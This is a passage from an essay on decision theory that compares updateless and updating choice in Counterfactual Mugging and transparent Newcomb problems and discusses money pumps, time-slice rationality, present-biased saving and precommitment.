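Christiano thinks the apparent differences between EDT and UDT in these cases are differences in what the agent wants. He compares Anna to a creature that rationally pursues its goals each day but gets new goals at midnight. On Monday it wants to make beautiful things, and on Tuesday it wants to make people happy. The creature isn't making a mistake when it neglects Monday's art on Tuesday, though on Monday it would have liked to prevent the change. Similarly, he thinks someone in front of the boxes starts out caring about all her possible selves in proportion to their probability, and when she sees that the big box is empty, she stops caring about the ones who see a full box.

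The obvious reply is that only her beliefs have changed, not her preferences. On this view, she cared about the actual world all along and has now learned more about which world that is.

For Nesov's game, the mathematics allows either description. After seeing tails, an agent who updates ranks policies by

Σ p(w) × c(w) × u(w, π)

where c(w) is 1 for worlds in which the coin landed tails and 0 for worlds in which it landed heads. (Dividing everything by ½ to make the probabilities add up to one doesn't affect the ranking.) If we attach c to p, she has become certain of tails. If we attach it to u, she has stopped caring about what happens on heads. An agent who follows UDT has c(w) = 1 everywhere. Her choices in the game will not tell us which description is right.

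Other choices give some support to Christiano. Suppose that after the coin lands tails, a bookmaker who predicts nothing offers Anna a bet that wins her $1 if the coin landed tails and loses her $1,000 if it landed heads. If she follows UDT she accepts, because a policy of accepting after seeing tails never loses her money. Judged by how she bets, which is the usual test of belief, she is as sure of tails as an agent who updates. She and that agent disagree only about acts that help or harm people in the worlds where the coin landed heads. That looks more like a disagreement about whose interests count than about how the coin landed.

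However, his account has a problem with the transparent boxes, where Anna's policy affects what she sees. Suppose that when she sees an empty box, she gives every world with a full box a value of zero. If her policy is never to take the small box, she has a 1% chance of seeing an empty box and getting nothing, which contributes 0. If her policy is always to take it, she has a 99% chance of seeing an empty box and getting $1,000, which contributes 990. So she takes it, as expected. But suppose she also owes $2,000, which she must repay whatever happens. The contributions become 0.01 × (−2,000) = −20 and 0.99 × (−1,000) = −990, so she leaves the small box. The debt is the same under every policy, so it should not change her choice. It does because worlds with an empty box now have negative value, and leaving the small box makes them less likely.

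To avoid this, she has to compare the policies by how well she does *given* that she sees an empty box, which is −$2,000 for one and −$1,000 for the other. But this means dividing by the probability of what she sees, which is updating. Christiano can still say that she has acquired a preference for doing well given what she sees, though he can't say simply that she has stopped caring about some of her possible selves, as he can in Nesov's game.

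The two puzzles also differ in who benefits. In the coin puzzle, the possible Anna who sees heads gets $10,000 if the Anna who sees tails would pay. In the box puzzle, leaving $1,000 behind when the box is empty doesn't make any Anna with a full box richer. It only makes it more likely that she has a full box in the first place. Her conflict there is therefore less like a quarrel between two copies who each want the money than Christiano's description implies.

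If only Anna's beliefs change between Monday and Tuesday, it is odd that on Monday she would pay to restrict her choice on Tuesday. On Tuesday she knows everything she knew on Monday and also how the coin landed, and people normally want decisions made by whoever knows most. Christiano's explanation is that her two selves want different things. Someone who thinks only her beliefs change can answer that better information is an advantage only when an act's value comes from its results in the worlds that are still possible. On Monday, much of the value of paying comes from Omega's expecting it, and by Tuesday that expectation can no longer help her. I think this answer works, but it requires giving up the idea that Tuesday's self must be the better judge of Monday's plan because she knows more.

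### The altruist who updates

Suppose Anna would give all the money to a malaria charity and judges worlds only by how many people get malaria in them. Her utility function then has the form U(w).

Her altruism doesn't keep her consistent if she updates. On Monday, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 for the charity. On Tuesday, after the coin lands tails, paying would cost the charity $100 and bring it nothing, so she refuses. When she sees that the box is empty, she takes the $1,000 because it can buy mosquito nets. She therefore abandons the same plans as an egoist who updates, even though her altruism was enough to keep her consistent when both copies existed.

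This counts against any version of Christiano's claim on which selfishness, or the "I" in people's preferences, causes the inconsistency. He doesn't make that claim about altruists, since he leaves it open whether they go on caring about worlds they have ruled out. But Anna still ranks complete histories the same way, and only the weights she gives them have changed. If that is a change of preference, then the family changed their preferences when they saw the rain, and everyone who learns anything changes theirs too. We can talk this way, but then the claim that EDT and UDT differ only in preferences is much less surprising.

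The claim is right that the disagreement isn't about evidence. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) says that acting updatelessly, where it differs from the alternative, means doing something that is, roughly speaking, bad by one's current lights. A person who cares only about this world will see Anna's payment as a waste of $100 but won't think she has miscounted anything. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai suggests that updating might be philosophically correct for people who have indexical values, which leaves open whether people should have such values. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) places the reason for paying outside the theory of choice and treats it as something like cooperation with one's past self.

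### Perhaps she is the prediction

So far Anna has assumed that what she sees is real. But an accurate predictor might make its predictions by simulating her in detail, and the simulated Anna would also see a coin showing tails, or an empty box.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea can go. They start from the original version of Newcomb's problem, in which the big box is opaque and may contain $1,000,000, and the other box contains $1,000. CDT normally recommends taking both, because the big box is already full or empty. But suppose that the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking only the big box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, and if she is real it costs her $1,000. On average she gains

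½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT now agrees with the plan she would have made beforehand.

The same reasoning works in Nesov's game, at least if Omega simulates Anna being asked for money only when the coin lands heads, to find out whether she has earned the $10,000. Someone who seems to see tails is then equally likely to be the real Anna after tails or the simulated one after heads. Paying costs $100 in the first case and wins the real Anna $10,000 in the second. Its expected value is $4,950, the same as on Monday, and she doesn't have to care about any world she has ruled out, because she hasn't ruled out heads.

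Whether she follows her plan can depend on how she divides her credence. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time because it tosses a coin, fills the big box at random on heads, and runs a simulation on tails. On heads she can only be the real agent, but on tails she could be the real agent or the simulation. Halfing gives each side of the coin half of her credence, so she has a ¼ chance of being the simulation. Thirding gives each of the three possible agents a third. With the usual amounts, both methods lead her to leave the $1,000. Now suppose the smaller box contains $400,000. In advance, taking only the big box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $650,000, so she plans to take only the big box. Thirding leads her to follow this plan, since it makes leaving the $400,000 worth ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, a gain of about $67,000.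 Halfing leads her to abandon it, since it makes leaving the $400,000 worth ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000, a loss of $50,000.

This reasoning assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to get the money. Christiano points out that an egoist inside the simulation has no reason to want this. By leaving the small box she can at best benefit a woman outside whom she no longer cares about, and there may be a 50% chance that she is the one outside and can have the $1,000. The reasoning therefore works for an altruist, who doesn't mind which Anna gives the money to the charity, but it is much weaker for someone who cares only about her own experiences.

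This approach also requires some strange beliefs. Not every prediction involves a simulation, and Bob doesn't simulate Alice in the card game. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction anyway, because anything that will act exactly as she does should count as a copy of her. In one of their examples, the agent's twin will face the same choice twice, and the twin's chance of cooperating rises nonlinearly with the agent's own. They model each of the twin's choices as usually following a vote among three simulations of the agent. The agent should then think it six times as likely that she is one of these simulations as that she is the real agent. They also show that if a small change in the agent's policy can change the environment's response abruptly, sometimes no reasonable assignment of credence will make CDT fit the best plan.

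A simulated agent also needs a view about what the simulation is for. A predictor might be running it to decide whether to reward people who *take* the small box, in which case leaving it would hurt the real Anna. Christiano considers the most extreme version of the idea, on which some version of him exists in every hypothetical situation that affects anything. He could then never fully update on what he sees, and CDT, EDT and UDT would all agree. He goes about halfway toward this view and is willing to give weight to worlds he "knows" don't exist, partly because he might be the one who doesn't exist.

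### Coins and digits

In the ordinary version of Nesov's game, Anna can tell herself that heads might have come up. If all possible outcomes happen in parallel universes, as AlephNeil says the philosophy behind UDT holds, then a real Anna somewhere gets the $10,000, and refusing to pay looks like ordinary selfishness towards her. Nesov rules this out in a postscript by supposing that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the universes. Almost nobody then gets the money, but the calculation on Monday doesn't change.

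*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* concerns the source of the two probabilities of ½ in that calculation. With a fair coin, it is natural to say that each outcome had a chance of ½ until the toss. But Omega could use a mathematical fact instead, such as whether a distant binary digit of a constant is 0 or 1. If Anna hasn't worked out the digit, she will give each answer a probability of ½, and paying is again worth $4,950 to her in advance. This time, however, the other outcome was never possible, and her probabilities reflect only the arithmetic she hasn't done.

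The difference between an untossed coin and an unknown digit matters for deciding which state of ignorance to plan from, even though on Monday she knows neither result and has to plan with whatever she knows. The obvious moment to plan from with the coin is just before the toss, when nobody could have known the result. There is no such moment for the digit. Someone who calculates faster might have known it for years, and for that person the advance value of paying was always either −$100 or $10,000, never $4,950. So someone can reasonably pay for the coin and refuse for the digit, provided that she cares only about what had a real chance of happening, and not about everything she once failed to rule out.

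*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes the case more uncomfortable by having Omega come back every week and use the same digit each time. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, Anna would soon get rich by paying. But the digit has gone against her and never changes, so she pays $100 a week forever. UDT on its usual assumptions keeps recommending that she pay, because the policy that looked best at the start still looks best from there. After ten years she has paid about $52,000 for the sake of a world in which calculating the digit gives a different result.

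## Whether inconsistency over time is irrational

Anna has gone back on her plans because a day passed, because a machine copied her and because a coin landed tails. Each time, she did what she most wanted at that moment. The usual argument for calling her irrational is that somebody could make money out of her.

### Charging Anna twice

Philosophers first made this argument about cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic choosing between three posts. The academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the difference in pay is so large. A dean charges $20 for each swap. If the academic starts with the full professorship, three swaps lead back to it at a loss of $60, and the dean can then repeat the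 process.

Anna's preferences are never circular on any one day, but a trader can exploit her reversal in a similar way. On 1 November she has a ticket for $100 on 1 December. The trader offers to swap it for a ticket for $110 on 2 December if she pays 50 cents. She accepts, because with her discount function the two tickets are worth 14.3 and 15.3 to her. On 1 December the trader offers to swap the tickets back for $5. She would now rather have $95 today than $110 tomorrow, so she accepts, and ends up with her original ticket and $5.50 less than she started with.

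| What Anna does | What she gets | Value to her on 1 November | Value to her on 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her ticket | $100 on 1 December | 14.3 | 100 |
| Swaps once | $110 on 2 December, less 50 cents | 14.8 | 91.7 |
| Swaps, then swaps back | $95 on 1 December, less 50 cents | 13.1 | 95 |

(The last column ignores the 50 cents, which she has already spent by December.)

The trader's scheme works only if Anna doesn't think ahead. If she knows on 1 November that she will swap back, she can see that the first swap would leave her with the bottom row, worth 13.1, so she keeps her ticket. Rabinowicz (2014) explains in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that the exploiter in such arguments must know no more than the victim, since losing money to someone better informed needn't be a sign of irrationality. The trader knows about the December offer, so Anna must know about it too, and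 she will then refuse the first swap.

Even a shortsighted Anna might be fairly safe in practice, because other traders would undercut the fees. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) shows that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even consumers who are wrong about what they will do later. Suppose a consumer has 3, 2 and 1 units in three successive periods. Her utility in each period is the logarithm of the amount she consumes, and she gives all later periods half weight. She can trade before she consumes in each of the first two periods.

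| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| With a monopolist, after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| With a monopolist, after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| With competing traders, after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With competing traders, after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the first period she wants to even out the other two periods, and in the second she wants to undo this. The monopolist sets terms that leave her barely willing to make each trade, and she ends up with less in every period. If competing traders exchange units one for one, she changes her mind just as often but ends up where she started.

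Competition protects her less well when trading is costly. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that such losses are plausible when there are transaction costs, but only for people with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. Such people are mistaken about the facts, which is different from having irrational preferences.

### What foresight costs

Anna escapes the trader by thinking ahead, but she gives up the $110 ticket, which on 1 November she wanted even after the 50-cent fee. She could have had it if she had trusted herself to refuse the December offer.

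Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, gives an example. At the start of a coffee break, you most want to watch one episode of a television show and then work, and you would rather watch none than two. But after one episode you will want another, and after two you will wish you had stopped at one. If you foresee this and expect to give in, you will watch nothing and have a boring break, even though at every point, including when you are tempted, you prefer one episode to none.

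A trader can also charge Anna for restricting her own later choices. Suppose she starts with the $110 ticket and knows that someone will offer her $95 for it on 1 December. For 60 cents, the trader will make the ticket impossible to sell. If she declines, she expects to end up with the $95, which is worth 13.6 to her on 1 November. If she pays, she will have the $110 less the 60 cents, worth 14.7. So she pays, though she could have had the whole $110 by refusing to sell.

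Gustafsson uses the same trick on the academic, who can now pay the dean at the start to keep the full professorship and receive no further offers. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate post, and if they refuse that too, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards and sees that they would accept the assistant post at the last stage. They would therefore accept the associate post at the second stage, since they prefer it to the assistant one. So they pay at the first stage, because they would rather have the full professorship and slightly less money than the associate post. They pay because they think ahead, even though they could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing three times.

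### Finding something to blame

Gustafsson grants that the first payment seems rational, given what the academic wants, but holds that the set of preferences that makes the payment necessary is irrational. The academic has all three preferences at once and keeps them throughout, as Gustafsson's set-up requires.

Anna has one ranking of the tickets on 1 November and another on 1 December. Each is consistent on its own, but they are inconsistent with each other. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any requirement about how they should be at a single time. If Anna is irrational because she is inconsistent over time, there must be a requirement of this kind. The fact that she loses money in a money pump doesn't by itself establish one.

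The waste is a reason to want such a requirement, since a consistent person gets for free what Anna pays 60 cents for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point with Parfit's case of a driver who finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him once you get there. Carlsmith would be willing to rig a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay, but he asks why, in that case, he shouldn't just pay without the bomb.

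The expense of Anna's condition is not enough to make it irrational. It would certainly be cheaper to be the sort of person who just pays, but someone with a bad back also pays for help that others don't need, and nobody thinks a bad back is irrational.

Demski offers a better argument, based on the idea that an agent is something whose parts serve common purposes. A chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats, and its heart pumps blood to the rest of its body. If we treat a series of choices as belonging to one agent, we should expect them to fit together too, and good advice to that agent shouldn't set one choice against another. Demski also suggests judging a way of deciding as an engineer would judge a design, by putting it into a situation and seeing how well it does on average.

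The engineer's test works well for the altruist who updates. Both before and after the coin toss, she ranks worlds by malaria cases, so we can score her on one scale, and paying Omega scores higher on average. Anna's discounting gives no single scale, because waiting for the $110 scores better by her 1 November standards and worse by her 1 December standards. To choose one of these as the score for the whole design, we would first have to decide which date's standards count.

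Demski considers another test that doesn't need a common scale. Choices conflict if some other way of deciding would be better by the standards of every moment at which the agent chooses. Swapping and swapping back fails this test, because on both days Anna would rather keep her ticket. But the reversal passes, because if she gives up the $110 ticket for $100 in December, no alternative is better by both days' standards. Keeping the $110 ticket is worse by her December standards. So the test rules out the losses a trader can inflict on her, but not the change of preference that makes them possible.

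Demski doesn't insist on complete consistency either. An agent might be unsure what it ultimately values and treat the result of a coin toss as part of the answer, because it wants its money in the real world, whichever world that is. It could then refuse Omega without being in conflict with itself.

### Time-slice rationality

Brian Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, denies that there are any basic requirements of consistency over time. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden defends two claims about it:

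- What attitudes you ought to have now does not directly depend on what attitudes you have at other times.
- Your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Memory still matters on this view, because what you remember is part of your present state of mind.

The view seems to be wrong about people like Fickle Frank, a physicist in Hedden's paper who favours three different interpretations of quantum mechanics between breakfast and lunch without learning anything new. Frank is plainly irrational, but physicists who disagree with each other need not be. Hedden answers that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, and that if they had the same evidence, they too would have to agree. Frank has the same evidence all day, so at least some of his beliefs don't fit it. We can criticise him for that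 without requiring him to keep the opinions he had at breakfast.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a duplication case like Anna's. A teletransporter destroys a woman's body in New York and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without first settling whether she is the woman from New York. Hedden concludes that rational requirements shouldn't refer to personal identity. Anna's case raises a corresponding problem for the view that a person must keep to her earlier plans. On that view, we would have to decide whether the copy with the choice is Anna before we could say whether she must give the other copy 2 units of pleasure.

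Hedden also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from your own perspective, which consists of your present state of mind. The attitudes you had last month are outside that perspective, just as facts about the world that you can't see are.

The paper is about belief, and the treatment of Frank does not apply straightforwardly to preferences. Frank's evidence limits what he may believe at any hour. Unless some facts determine what Anna ought to want, nothing similar limits her preference between $100 and $110, so the view that explains what is wrong with Frank does not imply that anything is wrong with her. Someone who thinks rationality requires consistency over time may see this as an objection to Hedden. But it could also mean that we criticise Frank for ignoring his evidence and have no corresponding complaint about Anna.

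Hedden has applied the same outlook to action, using another case of Parfit's. A young Russian nobleman with left-wing views will inherit $100,000 at sixty, and he knows he will be right-wing by then. He can now sign a contract giving $50,000 of it to the left, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to the right. Each donation looks good to him when he can make it, whatever he does at the other time. But the two donations cancel out, so at both ages he would prefer making neither donation to making both.

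Hedden holds that "ought" applies only to the decisions a person can make at a given moment. On this view, we can't say that the man ought not to sign and later give to the right, natural as that sounds, because the two acts are forty years apart. We have to judge his decisions one at a time. If he believed at twenty that he could settle his later conduct, he should have decided to sign and never to give to the right, and it was a mistake to sign and leave his later giving undecided. If he believed that he couldn't, signing at twenty and donating at sixty were both reasonable, even though together they wasted $100,000.

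A review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the worry that, on this view, it is hard to explain how people pursue goals that take time, as most do. A student who wants a degree has to choose a subject and stick with it for years. Hedden can reply that on most days the student still wants the degree, and so has reason enough to go to class. The view gives no further reason to a student who wakes up wanting something else. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the student has changed their mind or is only tired.

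### An intention is not a commitment

DiGiovanni uses Hedden's idea against updateless theories. On this view, you before and after seeing the boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem are two decision-makers with different evidence. If the earlier one can bind the later one to leave the small box, it should. But the earlier one's intention to leave it doesn't bind the later one, just as announcing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

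People often carry out unwelcome intentions. DiGiovanni thinks this is usually because something makes the act attractive when the time comes. Once you have worked up the willpower to go to the gym, the effort you have already made makes it easier to exercise than to go home. It is much harder to imagine looking at two open boxes and feeling worse about taking both than about taking only one.

The later self may well share the earlier self's values and want the large prize just as much, but it can see what is in the box and can't make the prize any more likely. A defender of UDT will say that the later self should choose the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that the policy makes the most money only when judged from before the boxes were visible, and the dispute is about whether to judge from that point.

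DiGiovanni also answers Carlsmith's question about the bomb. Suppose your mother, who values your life as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and can do no harm, demands that she burn $5. If she refused, nobody would ask why she didn't just burn it.

The comparison holds for the later self's interests, since neither the mother nor the rescued traveller can gain anything by paying after the rescue. But the driver never based his decision on what the mother would do. If he had picked the traveller up only because he expected the mother to pay, many people would think she owed him something. Their reason would be gratitude or fairness, which she could have towards anyone's rescuer, rather than a duty to be consistent with the traveller.

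### A creature that changes at midnight

Christiano's creature, which gets new goals each midnight, is a clear example of what time-slice rationality implies. Having wanted beauty on Monday gives it no special reason to keep making beauty on Tuesday. It might help Monday's project if, for instance, it expected something in return, but so might a neighbour with the same expectation. Whether we count it as one creature or a different one each day makes no difference to what it should do on Tuesday.

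Tuesday's creature does not seem irrational, but Anna may not be much like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inconsistency may be inevitable for people who have changed so much that no large, lasting concern unites their lives. The encyclopedia focuses instead on people who do have such concerns but serve them badly, like someone who always plans to save for retirement but always prefers one more small indulgence when the time comes.

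A simpler diagnosis applies to them. Thoma distinguishes a person's preferences from the underlying desires they are supposed to express. If your underlying desire is the same before, during and after the coffee break, then your wish for a second episode misrepresents that desire, and acting on the wish is a mistake *at the time*. We can say this without a rule about loyalty to earlier selves. If your underlying desires do change during the break, this explanation doesn't apply, and you are more like the midnight creature.

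Anna's discount function doesn't show whether her December preference reflects what she wants. If she takes the $100 every December and regrets it every January, that preference probably misrepresents what she wants. But if she has no regrets and cares more about what is close to her, her later desires don't count against her choice.

### One person's stages and two people

If Anna's stages are like separate people, they might cooperate as people do. Perhaps the December Anna should then keep the $110 as her side of a bargain. Thoma argues that this comparison with separate people fails however we think of the stages.

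Suppose first that the November Anna and the December Anna are separate agents. The December Anna then never agreed to anything, because she didn't exist in November. She is like a farmer who takes a break halfway through his harvest and comes back to find that a neighbour has finished it, expecting help in return. It would be nice of the farmer to help, but he can refuse without failing to pursue his own ends.

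Now suppose there is just one Anna, who made the plan and has since changed her mind. If you promise to help a neighbour with his harvest and he then decides he would rather do it alone, it would be bizarre to insist on helping. Anna is in the position of both farmers, because she made the promise and would receive the benefit, which she no longer wants. For the bargain to hold, she would have to be close enough to her November self to count the promise as her own, but not so close that her new preference replaces the old one, and Thoma doesn't see how she could be both.

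The stages differ from two people in other ways too. The November Anna can restrict the December Anna, who can't retaliate, and the two can't meet to negotiate. But they usually want much the same things, and both care about the January Anna, who will have to live on what is left. These differences affect how easily they can reach a good outcome, but none of them shows that the December Anna must obey a preference she no longer has.

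### Losing money with steady preferences

Inferring bad preferences from inconsistent choices is also risky because a theory of choice can produce inconsistency by itself. In Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, for example, Anna faces an opaque box and an empty transparent box. An accurate predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if and only if it expected her to take only that box. After choosing one box or both, but before looking inside the opaque one, she has to bet on whether the predictor was right about her. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

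| Anna's choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose she follows CDT. When she bets, she will be nearly certain that the predictor was right, so she will bet on that. Knowing this, she can decide on one box and expect $125. Taking both would then get her only $25, because she would lose the bet. She could also decide on two boxes and expect $25, since she would then lose $75 by taking one. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, prefers a version of CDT that picks the better of these two decisions. An agent who follows it takes one box and bets that the predictor was right.

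But in both columns of the table, the bottom row is $50 better than the top row, and the second row is $50 better than the third. So whichever of the two courses she takes, she knows in advance that some other combination of choices would have paid $50 more. All she wants is money, and the only thing she learns about the world between her two choices is what she has just done.

Ahmed uses the case against CDT. People who take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem say that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that another would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that if this principle is good for single acts, it should also be good for sequences of acts, and that CDT violates it for sequences. Schwarz replies that Anna can control only her present choice and has to treat her later choice like somebody else's. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would also have done better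 if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone.

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a variation in which binding herself would even make her poorer. She can also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. If she had to make both choices at once, the only plan CDT would allow is to toss the coin and bet that the predictor was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. She expects $125 if she makes the choices one at a time. This result depends on which version of CDT she follows, since a more permissive one would also let her carry out the coin plan one choice at a time.

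The philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a worse case in the comments on Schwarz's post. Anna chooses box A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle (A for B, B for C, C for A). A reliable predictor has predicted which box she will end up with. It left that box empty, and put $100 in the one after it and a bill for $100 in the one before it. Suppose she first picks A, and let x be her probability that she will keep it. Keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60, so according to CDT she should exchange it, whatever x is. She then pays $60 for box B, which is empty, although she could have picked B for free at the start. Schwarz thinks the right verdict depends on whether the predictor can foresee what an undecided person will end up doing. If it can, he finds the case worrying.

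Anna loses this $60 even though what she wants doesn't change. If she followed EDT and liked money just as much, she would treat her choice as evidence of what the predictor had done. She would expect whichever box she ended up with to be empty, so she would keep the first one.

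## Planning around, bargaining with or changing later preferences

In November, Anna would rather not take the $100 in December, even if there is nothing irrational about taking it then. Strotz described three ways people in her position behave. Some don't notice the problem and make a new plan every time they think about it. Strotz called them spendthrifts, and economists now call them naive. Others notice and bind themselves in advance, which he called precommitment. People who notice but can't bind themselves can look for the best plan that they will actually carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning, and economists call people who do it sophisticated. Some philosophers add that a person can be resolute and simply do what she planned.

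### Spreading $120 over three periods

Suppose Anna has $120 to spend over three periods and earns no interest on what she saves. She discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = ½ and δ = 1, so in every period she gives each later period half the weight of the present one. Spending c dollars in a period gives her a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c.

In period 0 she wants to maximise

ln c₀ + ½ ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂

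With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so she plans to spend $60, $30 and $30. In period 1 she has $60 left. Period 1 now has a weight of 1 and period 2 still has ½, so she spends $40 and leaves $20. If she is naive, this surprises her.

A sophisticated Anna works backwards from the end. In period 2 she will spend whatever is left. In period 1 she will spend two thirds of what she then has, which we can call R. So in period 0 she can only choose c₀, with R = 120 − c₀, and she maximises

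ln c₀ + ½ ln(⅔R) + ½ ln(⅓R) = ln c₀ + ln R + a constant

This is largest when c₀ and R are both 60. She therefore spends $60, $40 and $20, as the naive Anna does, but she foresaw this. Each choice is the best for her at the time, given what she will do later. *Who Are I*, a survey of this subject by He and Zhou (2021), calls such a strategy an intrapersonal equilibrium, because it treats her successive selves as players in a game.

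If she could lock $30 in an account until period 2, she would get her original plan of $60, $30 and $30. By her period 0 standards, the lock is worth about $3.50 of her $120, and foresight without a lock is worth nothing to her in this case.

Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people always spend the same amounts if their utility is logarithmic. With other utility functions they differ:

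| Utility of spending c | Plan in period 0 | Naive spending | Sophisticated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| √c | 80, 20, 20 | 80, 32, 8 | 82.8, 29.8, 7.4 |
| ln c | 60, 30, 30 | 60, 40, 20 | 60, 40, 20 |
| −1/c | 49.7, 35.1, 35.1 | 49.7, 41.2, 29.1 | 49.3, 41.4, 29.3 |

In the top row, Anna doesn't much mind uneven spending. When she realises that her period 1 self will spend most of what she saves, she sees less point in saving and spends a little more right away. In the bottom row, very low spending is terrible for her, so she saves a little more to protect herself from it in period 2.

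*Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) proves a general version of this for utility functions of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of uneven spending. The logarithm is the case θ = 1. When θ is above 1, sophisticated people save at least as large a share of their wealth as naive people in every period, and when it is below 1 they save at most as large a share. The direction doesn't depend on the shape of the discount function. Telling people about their bias towards the present need not make them save more because, as Groneck and colleagues point out, their later selves will know about it too. The result can fail when people have risky wages or can't borrow, because the share they spend later then depends on how much they have saved.

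### When foresight makes things worse

The sophisticated Anna in the top row does slightly better than the naive one by Anna's period 0 standards. But shortly before period 0, when all three periods were still in the future, she gave them equal weight. The naive Anna does better by those earlier standards, with a total utility of 17.4 against 17.3. According to He and Zhou, it is hard, and perhaps not meaningful, to decide which type of agent is superior, because there is no uniform standard for comparing them.

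The difference can be much larger when someone has to do something exactly once. Suppose Anna has a bottle of port that will give her 4 units of pleasure if she opens it this year, 7 next year, 12 in the third year and 20 in the fourth. She gives all future pleasure half the weight of present pleasure. If she is naive, she waits for two years because she expects to hold out for the 20, which counts as 10 to her now. In the third year she prefers 12 now to 20 later, which still counts as only 10, so she opens the bottle.

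If she is sophisticated, she knows she will open it in the third year at the latest. In the second year, waiting would be worth only half of 12, which is less than 7, so she would open it then. Waiting in the first year is therefore worth only half of 7, which is less than 4, so she opens it immediately and gets 4.

Now suppose the same numbers measure the unpleasantness of a job Anna has to do within four years. A naive Anna puts it off in the first year, since doing it next year seems only 3.5 units bad, half of the actual 7. She reasons the same way each year and ends up doing it in the fourth, when it is 20 units bad. A sophisticated Anna sees that if she doesn't do it in the second year, she won't do it until the fourth. Even at half weight, those 20 units seem worse to her than 7 now, so she does it in the second year.

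O'Donoghue and Rabin show in *Doing It Now or Later* that this pattern is general. Sophisticated people procrastinate less than naive people on tasks that are immediately unpleasant, but they are even more likely to take an immediate reward too soon. A small bias towards the present can severely harm only naive people when the task is immediately unpleasant, and only sophisticated people when the reward is immediate.

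Foresight often changes only what a person expects to do. Collins's *Sophisticated present bias* gives an example in which a naive person and a sophisticated person both take an early $100 instead of a later $110. The only difference is that the naive person had expected to wait.

### Binding one's later self

Precommitment gets Anna the outcome she planned. Strotz thought it was common, and counted Christmas savings clubs and some insurance policies as examples. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought joining the army was perhaps the supreme precommitment device open to most people, unless it was marrying in order to settle down. He added that people who do these things will probably regret them at some point, since otherwise they would not have needed to bind themselves.

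A commitment device can make a later choice less attractive without making it impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker who keeps putting off saving for retirement. She might join a scheme that takes money from her pay starting next month, charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Or, if she hates breaking promises, she could promise a friend that she will save. If no incentive would be strong enough, she needs something that takes the choice away, like the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast while he listened to the Sirens.

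Strotz was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. His answer was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will also give something up to keep their options open. In the example with logarithmic utility, the lock was worth $3.50 to Anna. But if there were any chance of an unavoidable $30 bill in period 1, she would refuse the lock even if it were free. With the other $30 locked away, the bill would leave her nothing to live on in that period, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A lock that opened for bills would solve this, provided she couldn't later invent a bill.

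Binding also gives one self's preferences priority over another's. Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers who share the income from an estate. The oldest living brother decides how to divide it, and everyone knows that the oldest will die each year. While he is in charge, he can set up an irrevocable trust or favour the brothers he likes. Strotz thought there was no good answer to which brother an outsider should support, or to which of a person's selves. In practice, though, he was willing to trust people's decisions about the rest of their lives if those decisions took effect only after a couple of years.

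### Resolute choice

A resolute Anna would spend $60, $30 and $30 without paying for a lock. The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier hold that this can be rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns, even if it doesn't always lead her to the act that best serves them. People who can stick to their plans do better than people who reconsider at every step, so the best way of deliberating includes some resoluteness.

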